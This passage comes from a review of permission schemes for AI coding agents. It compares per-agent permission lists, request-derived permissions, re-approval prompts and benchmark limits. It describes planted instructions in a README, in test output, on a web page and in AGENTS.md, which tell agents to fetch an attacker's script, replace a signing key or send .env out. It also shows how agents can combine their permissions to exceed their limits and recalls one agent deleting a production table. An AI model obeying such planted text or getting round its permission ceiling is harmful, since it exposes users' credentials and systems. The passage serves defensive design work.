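|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | The project, except .env | The test folder | No files |
| Writes | The login module and its tests | Nothing | Nothing |
| Commands | None | The login tests | None |
| Network | None | A local test database with invented customers | The framework's documentation site |
| Credentials | None | The test database's password | None |

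The main agent can't use the subagents' permissions itself, but it can grant them to each subagent because they are within the task's ceiling. None of the agents can reach a production key, so this arrangement also prevents the accident in which the agent emptied the production users table.

| List | Planted instruction it stops | Legitimate step it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | A README says to run a setup command that fetches an attacker's script | Installing a package that the tests really need |
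| Test runner | The test output says to replace the signing key | Updating stored test results after an intended change |
| Web reader | A web page says to send the contents of .env to a certain address | Checking which version of the framework the project uses |

The lists offer less protection in combination than each appears to offer alone. The test runner can't replace the signing key, but it can repeat the note in its report, and the main agent can edit the key file because it belongs to the login module. The developer could take the key file off the main agent's list, but then the agent couldn't complete the repair if that file really were the cause.

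The main agent can also write a test, which the test runner will run. Together they can run any Python program, even though the main agent can't run commands and the test runner can't write. CapScope controls which command starts but not what the project's code does afterwards, so the tests still have to run in a sandbox that blocks access to .env and to every address except the test database. Hegelich and colleagues found the same weakness in a policy that judges each action separately. Even an idealised version missed 4 of 12 attacks whose steps each looked acceptable.

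A permission list can't stop an agent from following bad advice if the agent is allowed to make the edit. If the web page recommends a login check that accepts any password, the main agent can add it. Someone has to catch that in the tests or the review.

### Requests that widen the permissions

A system that derives permissions from a request can also grant the permissions a malicious request needs. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee gave Claude the attacker's instructions, so a system like PAuth could have treated the theft as the task. Sharma and colleagues assume that the user reviews each task carefully before submitting it.

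Planted text can also influence the permissions that one agent requests for another. All three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through AGENTS.md. According to Bouras and colleagues, such attacks may succeed because an agent gets more access than its subtask needs, such as a whole folder instead of one file. They may also succeed because the planted text changes the subtask itself, so that the main agent or the harness selects the permission the attacker wants.

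The best response is a limit that the request can't change. Planted text couldn't push CapScope's agents beyond their ceiling, because the harness had frozen that ceiling before anyone read the repository. An organisation's permanent ban on sending credentials outside would likewise still apply if a deceived employee made the request. Such a ban protects only what its author thought to include, but writing it doesn't require predicting N for each task.

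### Whether the prompts come back

If an agent starts with few permissions, it will sometimes have to ask for more, and people approve repeated prompts by habit. CapScope's prediction left out a necessary permission in 2 of 75 runs. At that rate, agents would have made about 28 requests across the 1,047 sessions on Dostal's busiest day. At PAuth's rate on the original wording, 29 in 100, his agents would ask questions on roughly 6 to 12 of the 20 to 40 tickets they process in a night. Both rates come from small tasks, and Bouras and colleagues expect more omissions in large or long-running ones.

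Twenty-eight requests are far fewer than one for every shell command, and each concerns something unusual. Batching can reduce the number further, as in the elastic scheme's single question covering 22 repositories. That scheme also suggests that the owner add to the baseline any permission an agent leases in most of its recent tasks. Even if each addition is reasonable, the baseline can gradually become as broad as the original token.

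Nobody has tested whether owners answer these batched questions better than ordinary prompts, and Parkinson and colleagues list this as an open question. They also point out that a hijacked agent could spend the whole budget and block legitimate work. Subagents share their parent's budget, so one of them could use it up and stop the rest.

### Tests on made-up tasks

ToolPrivBench uses synthetic tasks, CapScope uses five small Python projects with one bug each, and PAuth includes no software development tasks. Real repositories have unclear instructions, unusual build tools and tests that depend on other services, which make N harder to predict. The published rates of wrongful refusal therefore probably understate how often it would happen in ordinary work.

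One advantage of artificial tasks is that the researchers know what each task needs. Reviewers of ToolPrivBench discarded scenarios in which an ordinary tool wasn't sufficient, so none of the remaining scenarios requires a powerful one. In a real repository, it can be hard to say afterwards whether an agent needed a permission or just found it convenient.

Some researchers have started to close this gap. *Lingering Authority* (2026) introduces PORTICO, which gives a coding agent temporary permissions and withdraws them afterwards. One of the paper's four sets of tests uses fixed versions of real repositories. *Aletheia* (2026) tests whether a particular coding task needs the permissions requested in a repository's rules.

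A company can also compare the permissions its agents hold with those they use. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. Unused permissions are good candidates for removal, although some may be needed in rare emergencies. The permissions an agent did use need closer review, because the agent may have chosen a powerful tool when retrying an ordinary one would have worked.
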